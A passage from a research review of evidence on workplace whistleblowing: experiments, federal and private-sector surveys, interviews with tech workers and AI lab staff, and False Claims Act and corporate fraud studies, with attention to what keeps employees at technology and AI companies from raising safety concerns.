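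The effect of closeness to the wrongdoer is better established. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they felt close to. If willingness follows a bell curve, about 68% of people would be more willing to report a distant colleague than the average person would be to report a friend. But people were 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report a peer than a superior. An earlier review had found that closeness encourages reporting, perhaps because the review didn't separate friendship from closeness in rank.

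An engineer should therefore find it easiest to report a peer she barely knows and hardest to report a boss who is also a friend. Senior managers usually decide whether to release a product, so rank would discourage reports about an unsafe release. The effect of rank was consistent across experiments, while the effect of friendship varied a lot. All 22 experiments measured intentions, and a friendship in a written scenario is a poor substitute for years of working together, so real friendships could have a much larger effect.

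### Rewards

Employers and governments can change what people gain by reporting, though they can't do much about friendships. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in *Whistleblowing* that rewards, fines for staying silent and even simple commands all made people more likely to report misconduct. According to Sommerfeldt, a reward from the employer raised the reporting rate from 41.4% to 94.7% in Stikeleather's experiment.

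One objection to rewarding people for reporting is that payment may weaken their moral reasons to do it. Butler and colleagues tested this with a game in which a manager could break the law to benefit the firm's employees at the expense of players who represented the public. In some versions, those players could send a smiley or frowning face to an employee who reported the manager. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken the influence of social judgement. But *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, in certain contexts, people reported less with an incentive programme than with no incentive.

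The seriousness of the misconduct may partly explain the conflict. Feldman and Lobel asked 2,000 employees to predict what they and others would do if their company defrauded the government on a construction contract. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that money had more influence on people who lacked an internal motive to report, for instance because the misconduct seemed minor. But these were predictions, and people who overestimate their own courage may also underestimate how much a reward would sway them. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards that benefit others instead of the whistleblower motivated people no less than cash did.

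Rewards can also damage working relationships. Sommerfeldt asked people to imagine working for a landscaping company where one colleague had reported another. Participants were less willing to cooperate with the whistleblower than with a colleague who had not observed the misconduct. They were even less willing if the whistleblower had received $300, because they suspected selfish motives. When Sommerfeldt kept the whistleblower's identity secret, the reward no longer made a difference, but participants became less willing to cooperate with everyone in the group. Real reward programmes can pay far more than $300, and an imagined colleague may provoke weaker feelings than a real one.

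### Weak and strong sanctions

People may also stay silent because they expect nothing to happen to the wrongdoer. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, Krügel and Uhl (2023) had 354 students play ten rounds of a game in groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe 100 points or a risky 150. Each risky choice added a 0.3% chance that all three players would lose everything. In some groups, players could pay 10 points to report a colleague who had taken the risk, and the colleague had a 50% chance of losing the extra 50 points.

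Players reported only 71 of 651 risky choices (11%) under this weak penalty. They also took the risk 56% of the time, compared with 42% in groups that had no reporting system and always paid the bonus. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Krügel and Uhl suspect that a weak penalty makes misconduct seem like something people can pay for, which eases their conscience. The penalty barely deterred players, who took the risk again 81% of the time after being reported, compared with 84% when nobody had reported them.

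Another 60 students played under a harsher rule, in which a player reported by a colleague always earned 25 points for the round. They made only 44 risky choices in 600 decisions, and their colleagues reported 19 of them (43%). Each risky choice had two witnesses, and the chance that a given witness would report it was 27%, up from 5.5% under the earlier rule.

Reporting still cost 10 points (ten cents), so the increase supports the prediction that people report more when they expect it to achieve something. In the groups with the weak penalty, a few participants said they hadn't reported because a report couldn't reduce the risk of losing everything. Krügel and Uhl made the penalty harsher and more certain at the same time, so their results don't show which change mattered. Because the reports were anonymous and cost so little, employees who fear for their jobs may need more than tougher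 discipline for wrongdoers before they report.

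## Surveys of employees who saw wrongdoing or had ethical concerns

Surveys cover wrongdoing that employees saw in their own jobs, whereas experimenters have to invent the wrongdoing and their participants usually have little to lose. But survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

The best source for a reporting rate is the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of US federal employees, analysed in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019). The board invited 71,970 full-time employees to take part, and 42,020 (58%) did. About one in ten of those who answered the question, 3,770 people, said that in the past year they had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency.

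Of these observers, 1,764 reported the activity to someone able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of Congress, and 1,312 did not report it. Another 601 told only friends, relatives, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and 93 did not answer. Dungan and colleagues excluded those 694 people, which gives a reporting rate of 57% (1,764 of 3,076). Among all observers, the rate is 47%.

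Both figures are far above the 9.4% of students who reported a dangerous study in the Dutch laboratory experiment. But reporting was easier for the federal employees, who had up to a year to do it and counted as whistleblowers if they told their immediate supervisor. Only 359 of them went outside the agency, and 272 of those had also reported inside it. The other 87, about 2% of all observers, went only to outsiders. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's famous cases went to outsiders eventually, so the cases that reach the news are very unusual.

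Of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, 60% had seen waste, such as badly managed programmes, and only 4% (about 150 people) had seen a practice that endangered public health or safety. The overall reporting rate is therefore a weak guide to how often employees report the kind of hazard that worries staff at an AI company.

The rate could also be wrong because of who answered. If people who stayed silent about what they saw were half as likely to return the survey as people who reported it, the true rate would be about 40% instead of 57%. But the board surveyed only current employees, so it missed anyone who had reported something and then resigned or lost their job, which could have made the rate too low.

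### What set the reporters apart

Dungan and colleagues condensed more than 100 survey questions into 14 factors and tested how well each one predicted reporting, holding the others constant. Overall, 1,764 people reported and 1,312 did not, so the odds of reporting were 1.34 (1,764/1,312). Concern for others had an odds ratio of 1.32, which means the odds were 1.32 times as high for each additional point on a five-point scale. Starting from the overall odds, an employee who scores one point higher has odds of about 1.77, or a 64% probability of reporting instead of 57%.

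The table does the same sum for other factors, starting each time from the average rate of 57%.

| Factor | Odds ratio per point | Reporting rate after a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 1.32 | 64% |
| Knowing which bodies handle reports | 1.16 | 61% |
| Seeing the organisation as fair | 1.13 | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | 1.00 | 57% |
| Loyalty | 0.88 | 54% |
| Wanting anonymity and protection | 0.85 | 53% |
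| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness | 0.83 | 53% |

Some of the scales have four points and others five, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Concern for others had the largest effect, but it was modest. An employee whose concern was one standard deviation above average would have a 63% chance of reporting, compared with 51% for an employee one standard deviation below.

The result for loyalty became marginal once Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it cost, while concern for others still mattered. Their measure of loyalty also includes worries about getting on with co-workers and being seen as disloyal. These worries are partly about oneself, so the measure mixes conscience (C in the decision inequality) with personal cost (K).

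People who reported may also have described themselves as caring to make sense of what they had done, and people who kept quiet may have overstated their loyalty for the same reason. To address this, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 other American workers about their values and workplaces before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were again important, and were the only factors that predicted whether people said they would report wrongdoing. But this survey didn't measure what people had actually done, so the problem remains for findings about actual reporting.

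Values did not predict whether the federal whistleblowers reported internally or externally, so these data do not support some earlier writers' view that external whistleblowing is antisocial. Employees were more likely to report internally if they thought their organisation was fair or had taught them how to report wrongdoing. The effect of fairness was small. A one-point rise in perceived fairness would increase the share who reported internally from about 80% to 82%. Some of that difference may come from how managers handled the complaints, because an employee whose manager ignored a complaint would probably go outside and also think less of the agency.

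The finding about knowledge has the same problem. Understanding the role of an inspector general may make employees more willing to report, but employees can also learn about that role by reporting.

### Whether fear keeps people silent

The table shows that employees who were more afraid of reprisal said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing in future, as expected. Yet they were just as likely as less fearful employees to have reported the wrongdoing they had already seen.

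The timing of the question seems the likeliest explanation. The board asked people who had already decided whether to report how much fear of retaliation would matter if they saw wrongdoing "tomorrow". An employee who reported a problem last spring and then missed a promotion would now be a whistleblower who fears retaliation. If enough people had that experience, their answers would hide any tendency for fear to silence others. A less likely explanation is that people worry about retaliation when they imagine reporting, but act on other grounds when the time comes.

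A 1984 analysis of federal employees by Miceli and Near, which Bjørkelo and Bye describe, fits this explanation. Employees who had reported wrongdoing outside the organisation thought retaliation most likely, followed by those who had seen wrongdoing but stayed silent, those who had reported it only inside, and those who had seen none. Fear of retaliation can hardly have driven people to report to outsiders, so at least some of that fear probably came from how their organisations had treated them.

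Another result in the federal survey suggests that fear may matter. Employees who said anonymity and protection from reprisal would be important in encouraging them to report were less likely to have reported. This measure overlaps with fear of reprisal, so when both are included in the same calculation, one can absorb the effect of both.

Oelrich asked about fear in a better way. In 2017, Oelrich surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia about serious economic crimes, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Those who had suspected such a crime said whether they had reported it and how afraid they had been before deciding. The rest imagined such a case and answered matching questions. Of the 233 people who had faced a real decision and described it, about 43% had reported their suspicion. That is somewhat lower than the federal rate, perhaps because suspecting wrongdoing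 is weaker evidence than seeing it.

In this survey, people were about eight percentage points less likely to have reported for each extra point of fear on a five-point scale. Among people who only imagined a case, the effect was about a quarter as large, so people seem to underestimate how much fear would affect them. The size of that difference is uncertain, though, because the effect of fear was nearly the same in both groups when Oelrich compared the real decisions with only the most definite hypothetical answers ("very likely" and "very unlikely").

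Oelrich's scale covers more than retaliation. Its three questions covered fear of negative consequences at work, doubt that one's identity would stay confidential, and fear that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly. The last is a worry about achieving nothing, so it belongs under p in the decision inequality, not K. Observers who stayed silent may also remember more fear than they felt, because fear is a respectable reason for having done nothing.

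Even so, Oelrich's evidence is more convincing than the federal result, because the questions were about the decision that respondents had faced. The two groups also faced different risks, since American civil servants are usually harder to fire than private-sector employees, and reporting a badly run programme is less dangerous than accusing colleagues of fraud. Fear probably does keep some people silent, and the position of staff at AI companies is closer to that of Oelrich's respondents.

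Company procedures also mattered. Oelrich counted whether employees knew of a compliance officer, a code of conduct or relevant training, and whether they thought a colleague who took a bribe would face a written warning or a review by management. Each additional item was associated with a rise of about 15 percentage points in the chance of having reported. The procedures did not make people less afraid, but they may have helped by showing employees what counts as wrong and whom to tell. Their effect may be overstated, because Oelrich treated "I don't know" as a "no", and people who have reported something are more likely to know whether their firm has a compliance officer.

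In a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, cited by Bjørkelo and Bye, employees who felt they had leverage in the situation were more likely to have reported wrongdoing. The odds ratio was 2.34, compared with 1.43 for having a proactive personality. This supports the prediction that people act when they think acting will work. But employees whose reports succeeded will probably remember feeling influential, so the true effect may be smaller.

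### Intentions as a guide to actions

Researchers have much more data on what people say they would do than on what they have done. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people. Personal traits, workplace conditions and features of the wrongdoing all predicted intentions to report wrongdoing better than they predicted actual reporting.

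Part of the reason may be that intentions are easier to predict than actions. Someone who says that whistleblowing is admirable, and a minute later that they would blow the whistle, is giving nearly the same answer twice. An employee facing a real decision also has to deal with a particular boss, particular documents and perhaps a mortgage. Few surveys measure any of these.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found an average correlation of only 0.05 between intending to report and having reported, according to Bjørkelo and Bye. This figure comes from only two studies and may understate how closely people's intentions match their behaviour. In one of the studies, researchers asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away french fries, and whether they had reported such a theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but some of the workers who had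 reported a theft may have regretted it and decided never to do so again. Similarly, in a study of Chinese bank employees, those who had blown the whistle before were somewhat less willing to do it in a hypothetical case (the correlation was −0.20).

To test fairly whether people's stated intentions to report wrongdoing match what they do, researchers would have to record those intentions first and then follow the same people. Bjørkelo and Bye found no study that had done this. Such a study would need a very large sample, because only about one federal employee in ten sees any wrongdoing in a year. Of 10,000 federal employees surveyed, about 1,000 would face a real decision in that time.

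The timing problem can also create correlations that have little to do with the decision to report. Job satisfaction had no correlation with intentions to report (−0.01) but a positive one with having reported (0.19). The second figure doesn't show that satisfied employees are more likely to report. People who reported a problem and were miserable afterwards have often left, and those who stayed may be more satisfied because their managers listened to them.

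The largest review of the subject, *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), relies mainly on hypothetical cases. Of its 217 studies, which had 289,458 participants in total, 117 presented an imaginary case of wrongdoing, 70 asked about people's general views, and only 30 (14%) asked about events that had happened. The review's largest sample, 42,020 people, comes from the same 2010 federal survey and makes up about 15% of all participants, so agreement between the review and that survey is weaker evidence than it appears.

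Studies conflict on how gender and seniority affect willingness to report, but are more consistent on moral views. Of the 12 that compared men and women, five found women more willing and seven found men more willing. One study found senior staff more willing than their juniors, while four found lower-level employees, such as supervisors, more willing than senior managers. Six of seven studies found that people with stronger moral views about an issue were more willing to report, and the seventh found a partial effect.

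Half of the studies had fewer than 225 participants, so chance probably explains some of the conflict. The rest may reflect real differences between workplaces. Seniority gives an employee more influence, which raises p, and usually a better-paid job to lose, which raises K. Which effect matters more could easily vary between organisations. Oelrich found that rank, tenure and gender made no significant difference to what people had done. Demographic profiles are therefore unlikely to help predict which engineers at a technology firm will object.

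### Software engineers and tech organisers

Most of the evidence on technology staff comes from interviews, which can show how people decide what to do but not what share of them report their concerns. The interviews also cover concerns about lawful conduct, which make up much of what troubles engineers.

In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt they could do about them. The concerns ranged from individual bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses and privacy. Even engineers with a fair amount of influence often could not resolve their concerns, because their circumstances were insecure or because their employers had reasons to carry on. The engineers had already noticed a problem and judged it wrong, but they did not see a way to change it.

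Some employees don't know how their work is used, or find out too late to object. In their review of earlier research, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, note that companies divide technical work into modules, which leaves engineers feeling detached from what later happens to their code. An engineer who maintains a general-purpose image classifier may not know that a customer uses it to choose targets. Sum and colleagues also interviewed a data labeller who came to believe that the work had helped to build AI weapons used in Gaza. Nobody had asked for the worker's consent to that use, and by then the worker could not take the data back.

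Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American tech workers and union staff at 28 workplaces, all of whom had helped organise collective action. They recruited through social media, the Tech Workers Coalition's online chat, flyers at a conference, and personal referrals. Most interviewees worked full time at technology companies, but some were contractors, customer support staff or gig workers.

Most of the campaigns began with pay, layoffs or discrimination. Many organisers also objected to their companies' part in climate change, policing or war, and saw these issues as inseparable from the fight over working conditions. Both kinds of grievance are about having a say in what the company does. Combining them also makes tactical sense, because an engineer who cares little about a military contract may still join a union for better severance pay, which gives the union more members when it objects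 to the contract.

Several interviewees were unemployed, some for well over a year, which contradicts the common picture of tech workers as people who can easily find another job. One said a round of layoffs made organising harder because people worried they would be next. Employees with H-1B visas had to be especially careful, because their right to stay in the United States depended on a particular employer. They could lose their home as well as their income, so speaking up may be several times riskier for them than for a colleague who does the same work. If a team with many visa holders raises no objections, that is therefore weak evidence that its members agree.

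Job insecurity can also push people towards collective action. In two of the campaigns, workers began to organise after the company fired colleagues who had spoken up. A dismissal shows everyone the risk of objecting alone, which makes objecting as a group more attractive. A company can sometimes achieve more by offering employees a way out than by threatening them. At one firm, managers offered every employee a payment to leave. So many people accepted that the union collapsed, and some of them later regretted leaving because they couldn't find equally good work.

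This matches Hirschman's worry that people who can easily leave will not bother to complain. One organiser was frustrated by colleagues who wouldn't get involved because they were already looking for another job, and wanted to scream, "But where are you going to go?" If Hirschman is right, a weak job market discourages employees from speaking up because losing a job is worse, but also encourages them to because they can't just leave quietly. The interviews can't show which effect is larger.

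Several remarks fit Granovetter's threshold model. One worker became comfortable with supporting a union only after seeing colleagues do so on the company's Slack. Secret channels protected people from managers watching for union activity, but also hid the support that would have encouraged others to join. Management could also exploit organisers' need for visible support. One company shut its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of a union drive, which left organisers unable to tell who still worked there.

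All of this evidence comes from people who acted, so, like Beri and Baker's cases, it can't show how they differed from colleagues who didn't. Sum and colleagues also recruited participants partly through activist networks, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns. The researchers left out some findings that employers could use against unions, which was probably right but may make their account one-sided.

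### Staff at frontier AI labs

There is even less evidence about staff at frontier AI labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report for the US government which claimed that workers at some leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. One author told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". If that was true, many people at the labs had already passed the first steps towards acting, and the question is why so few went further.

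One possible reason is that employees distrust the official channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of employees in AI, interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs. It published some of what they said in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many of the insiders did not know, understand or trust their employer's system for reporting concerns. One felt "not well-informed" about the procedures and thought it would be uncomfortable to ask. Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder.

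If even asking how to report a concern feels risky to employees, a lab could easily remove the need to ask by sending everyone the policy. The federal results suggest that this would help a little, since employees who knew which bodies handle reports were somewhat more likely to have made one. Distrust would be harder to fix, and Oelrich's respondents were no less afraid at companies with more procedures.

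AIWI's interviews show that such doubts exist at the labs, but not how common they are, because people who distrust their employer's channels are more likely to talk to a whistleblowing charity. AIWI also has a cause to promote, although that does not make the quotations less genuine.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by a commercial firm, Movchan Agency. In the survey, 82% of the AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

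This 82% doesn't show that AI workers are much more timid than the people in the federal survey, because the two surveys measured different things. The federal survey covered what people did about the wrongdoing they saw in one year, while Movchan asked whether workers had ever held back. If each worker had had ten concerns and kept quiet about any given one with a probability of 16%, the chance of having kept quiet at least once would be 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or just over 82%. The same figure would therefore fit a workforce that raises roughly five of every six concerns.

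The question also grouped safety with accuracy and capability, so it would count someone who didn't mention that a sales demonstration was misleading. And "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models. The reasons people gave are more informative than the 82%. A worker can't escape industry-wide blacklisting by changing jobs, and unvested equity ties people to their current firm. Both raise K above the cost of losing a salary.

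AIWI has worked with Coventry University to develop a survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from raising concerns, how they judge a concern and which channels they know about. The university's ethics board approved the questions, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

AIWI has to reassure people who are afraid of their employers while keeping out people who don't work at a lab. Respondents don't have to name their company, and AIWI promises not to record internet addresses or metadata. But to catch impostors, it also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey and to include small questions that only an insider could answer. Cautious employees might notice that monitoring metadata contradicts the promise and decide not to finish the survey.

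People choose whether to take part, so even if everyone answered honestly, the survey would not measure the share of lab staff who distrust internal channels. To estimate that share, AIWI would need the labs' cooperation or some way to sample employees at random. It could get closer to a reporting rate by first asking people whether they had seen a serious problem, as the Merit Systems Protection Board does.

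Employees also withhold concerns when they do answer surveys. Tamme and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm that asked staff to rate several aspects of their work and then had an AI system interview them aloud about the same subjects. In 20–41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a good rating, an employee gave a favourable score and then voiced a substantial concern about the same thing. Employees tended to soften their concerns even in the interviews. They may have been more guarded than they would be with an outsider, because their employer was asking. A lab that relied on its own satisfaction scores could easily believe that its staff trusted the reporting system when they did not.

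Counting the people who speak out publicly would not solve the problem either. AIWI collected cases from frontier AI companies and other large technology firms, and found that over the past year many more insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists than under their own names.

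## Company records, fraud cases and lawsuits against defence contractors

Surveys can show who reported wrongdoing, but they rarely show what the employer did next. Court cases, hotline records and enforcement actions are better for that because they cover how firms behaved and don't depend on employees' memories. Most of them concern fraud, though, which is easier to prove and punish than a lawful project that an employee thinks is dangerous.

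### Who exposes large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against American firms with at least $750 million in assets, leaving out cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per fraud to find out who set off its exposure, which was sometimes someone other than the person journalists called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

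The firms' own managers disclosed about 30% of the frauds, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed only 7%. The true share for employees is probably higher, because insiders may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and regulators who exposed frauds.

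The 17% is a share of frauds, so it does not measure what share of the employees who knew about a fraud exposed it. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If ten employees knew about each of the 152 frauds, and one of them exposed it in 27 cases, fewer than 2% of those who knew went public. Others may have complained to a manager without success.

Most of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud seem to have suffered for it. Ten of them hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names came out, 14 (82%) said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. With so few cases, the true rate for whistleblowers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 96%. Dyck and colleagues argue that the consequences for the average employee would be even worse, because people who expected the worst would have kept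 quiet. But, as with Beri and Baker's famous cases, the data leave out complaints that managers handled well, which biases the 82% figure upward.

Financial rewards seem to have made a large difference. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for how regulated an industry was and how many layers of management its firms had. Rewards did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since healthcare had a smaller share of frivolous shareholder suits than other industries.

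However, these percentages imply that the sample had only about 22 healthcare frauds, and that employees exposed nine of them. Healthcare workers may also have reported more because patients were at risk. The laboratory experiments in which rewards raised reporting rates make the result more convincing.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, led employees to expose more frauds. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. But the result agrees with Near, Dworkin and Miceli's earlier conclusion that legal procedures did little to make organisations respond. A promise of protection reduces what employees expect to lose by reporting (K in the decision inequality) only if they believe it.

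### How the False Claims Act works

Whistleblowers in healthcare can claim a share because of the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that lets a private person sue a firm for cheating the federal government. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit, and it has four main steps.

1. An employee who has evidence that the firm knowingly overcharged the government files a lawsuit on the government's behalf.
2. The court keeps the suit secret ("under seal") for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the Justice Department investigates.
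3. The department decides whether to join the suit. If it declines, the employee can carry on alone.
4. If the suit succeeds, the firm owes up to three times what the government lost, plus penalties. The employee usually receives 15–25% of the money if the government joined and 25–30% if it did not.

The most important step in a *qui tam* suit is the government's decision whether to pursue it. Suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued have produced 87% of the money from *qui tam* cases since October 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. This fits Near and Miceli's prediction that complaints succeed more often when a powerful person or body takes them up, although the government presumably also picks the strongest cases. The government can also end a suit that it declined to join, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in the *Polansky* case in 2023, according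 to Whistleblower Network News' *Booz Allen Whistleblower to Receive Nearly $70 Million*.

In 2010 Congress created a separate SEC programme for people who report violations of securities law. They supply information instead of suing, and can receive 10–30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. Awards were rare at first, and only 34 people had received one by 2016.

### Defence contractors

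Defence scandals did much to shape the modern False Claims Act. In the mid-1980s, newspapers reported that contractors had charged the Pentagon hundreds of dollars for a hammer or a toilet seat, and investigators were looking into many of the largest suppliers for fraud. The existing law was little help because in 1943 Congress had cut the whistleblower's share of the money recovered and barred suits based on information the government already had. Courts applied this bar even to people who had given the government the information themselves.

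In 1986 Congress relaxed the bar, raised damages from double to triple and guaranteed successful whistleblowers a minimum share. It also let employees sue over retaliation. Whistleblowers filed 31 suits in the 1987 fiscal year and 1,297 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The table shows the Justice Department's recoveries over time, with defence suits in brackets in the last column.

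| Fiscal year | Total recovered | From defence cases | Defence share | Whistleblower suits filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $176 million | $149 million | 85% | 53 (33) |
| 1995 | $511 million | $251 million | 49% | 269 (88) |
| 2005 | $1.43 billion | $120 million | 8% | 407 (49) |
| 2015 | $3.16 billion | $283 million | 9% | 639 (36) |
| 2025 | $6.89 billion | $634 million | 9% | 1,297 (41) |

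The 2025 total was a record, and more than double the average of the previous ten years. But Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries Over $6.8 Billion* (2026) notes that it came from cases whistleblowers and the government filed over many years, so it is a poor measure of how much fraud employees were reporting in 2025. It also includes two unpaid healthcare judgments, worth $1.6 billion and $290 million, which were still under appeal according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. This is why whistleblowers' awards that year came to only 6% of the recoveries from their suits, compared with 16% since 1986.

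Employees now file fewer than half as many suits against defence contractors as they did in 1995. Contractors may have become more honest, or their staff may have become less willing to sue. We can't tell which from the counts, because nobody knows how many employees saw fraud and said nothing.

One of the largest defence-related awards went to Sarah Feinberg, a Marine veteran who worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. She alleged that the firm was charging the American government for losses on commercial and foreign work, including contracts in Saudi Arabia. According to Orrick's *Booz Allen FCA Settlement* (2023), she said she had raised the problem with the firm's leaders without success before she resigned. She sued in 2016. The government closed a criminal investigation in 2021 without bringing charges, and Booz Allen settled the civil case in 2023 for $377.45 million. The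 firm said it had always believed it acted lawfully.

The law set Feinberg's award at 15–25% of the settlement, or between $56.6 million and $94.4 million. Washington Technology's *Booz Allen to pay $377M over improper billing allegations* (2023) reports that she stood to receive $69.8 million, or 18.5%. That left the government with about $308 million. If her lawyers took 40%, she would have kept about $42 million before tax, or $6 million for each of the seven years the case lasted. The settlement equalled about 6% of the firm's annual government contracts, which Fortune (2023) says were worth $6.5 billion.

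When Feinberg sued, she could not have known that she would win anything. The invented engineer from earlier kept quiet because objecting was worth $25,000 to her and had an expected cost of $30,000. A 1% chance of a $1 million award would add $10,000 to the benefits, enough for her to speak up. But suing an employer is much riskier than objecting in a meeting. If the engineer thought a lawsuit had an 82% chance of costing her a job worth $200,000 more than the next best one, her expected cost would be $164,000, and she would need about a 14% chance of the award for suing to be worthwhile.

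### Whether firms behave better afterwards

A settlement compensates the government but may not change how the firm behaves. In January 2025 Booz Allen paid another $15.875 million to settle claims that a subsidiary had submitted fraudulent bills for military training simulators, according to the Department of Justice's *Booz Allen Agrees to Pay $15.875M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations* (2025). The firm may still have learned from Feinberg's case, since such claims often concern work done many years earlier. To find out whether reporting changes firms, researchers need to compare many firms before and after a report.

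Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 large public companies. Between 2003 and 2010, an employee of each had complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. After the complaints, these companies misreported their finances significantly less and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies that had no known complaint. The improvement lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

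This is the most direct evidence that whistleblowing changes what firms do. Every complaint alleged retaliation, so a firm can apparently punish an employee for speaking up and still change the conduct the employee objected to. Wilde argues that firms change because managers take a complaint as a sign that regulators may soon look more closely.

But part of the improvement might have happened without the complaints. The accused companies were much more likely than others to be misreporting before the complaint, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. Firms with unusually bad accounts tend to become more normal over time, partly because a firm can inflate its profits for only so many years. Comparing the accused companies with similar firms reduces this problem, but can't remove it if employees complain just as a fraud is about to collapse. And the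 result covers only complaints that reached a federal agency.

Most complaints never go that far. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports made through the hotlines and other reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. The reports covered harassment, theft and workplace safety as well as accounting. In a 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch write that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits.

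They compared companies whose use of the systems differed by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five out of six companies do. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less.

Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. The data also fit another explanation, that well-run companies both encourage their staff to report and get sued less. Companies with weaker governance and more questionable accounting did receive fewer reports. But serious problems should produce both more reports and more lawsuits, which would make the benefit of reporting look smaller than it is. We can't tell how large the effect is without an experiment, such as promoting the hotline at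 a random half of a company's offices. Still, the study is good evidence that a lack of reports should not reassure managers.

Whistleblowers may also change firms indirectly, by making punishment more severe. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) covers all 1,133 American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2012. A whistleblower had complained in 145 of them. In those cases, firms paid an average of $77 million more than in comparable cases without a whistleblower, culpable employees together paid $39 million more, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. Over the 145 cases, the extra penalties come to about $16.9 billion, or 21% of all penalties in the period.

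The comparison controls for the firm's size, how long the violation lasted, how far the share price fell and how many top executives were involved. But the worst frauds probably have more witnesses, and no set of measurements captures everything that makes a fraud serious. Call and colleagues also counted any complaint made before regulators finished, so some whistleblowers may have come forward only after a big case became public. Both problems would make whistleblowers look more useful than they were.

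The published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), covers only actions since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It again found larger penalties and longer sentences when a whistleblower was involved, and also found that regulators began proceedings sooner. Neither version covers complaints that regulators ignored. One man warned the SEC five times about Bernie Madoff's investment fraud and says nobody listened until it was too late.

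Larger penalties should deter other firms, and there is some evidence that they do. A study by Lee, described by Chicago Booth, found signs that accounting fraud became less likely after companies came under state versions of the False Claims Act. Audit firms also cut their fees for these companies by about 5%, which suggests that they saw less risk of fraud. Managers have reason to fear publicity too. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, in the five days around news of a whistleblower's allegations, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that the firm had manipulated its earnings.

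### What carries over to lawful but dangerous technology

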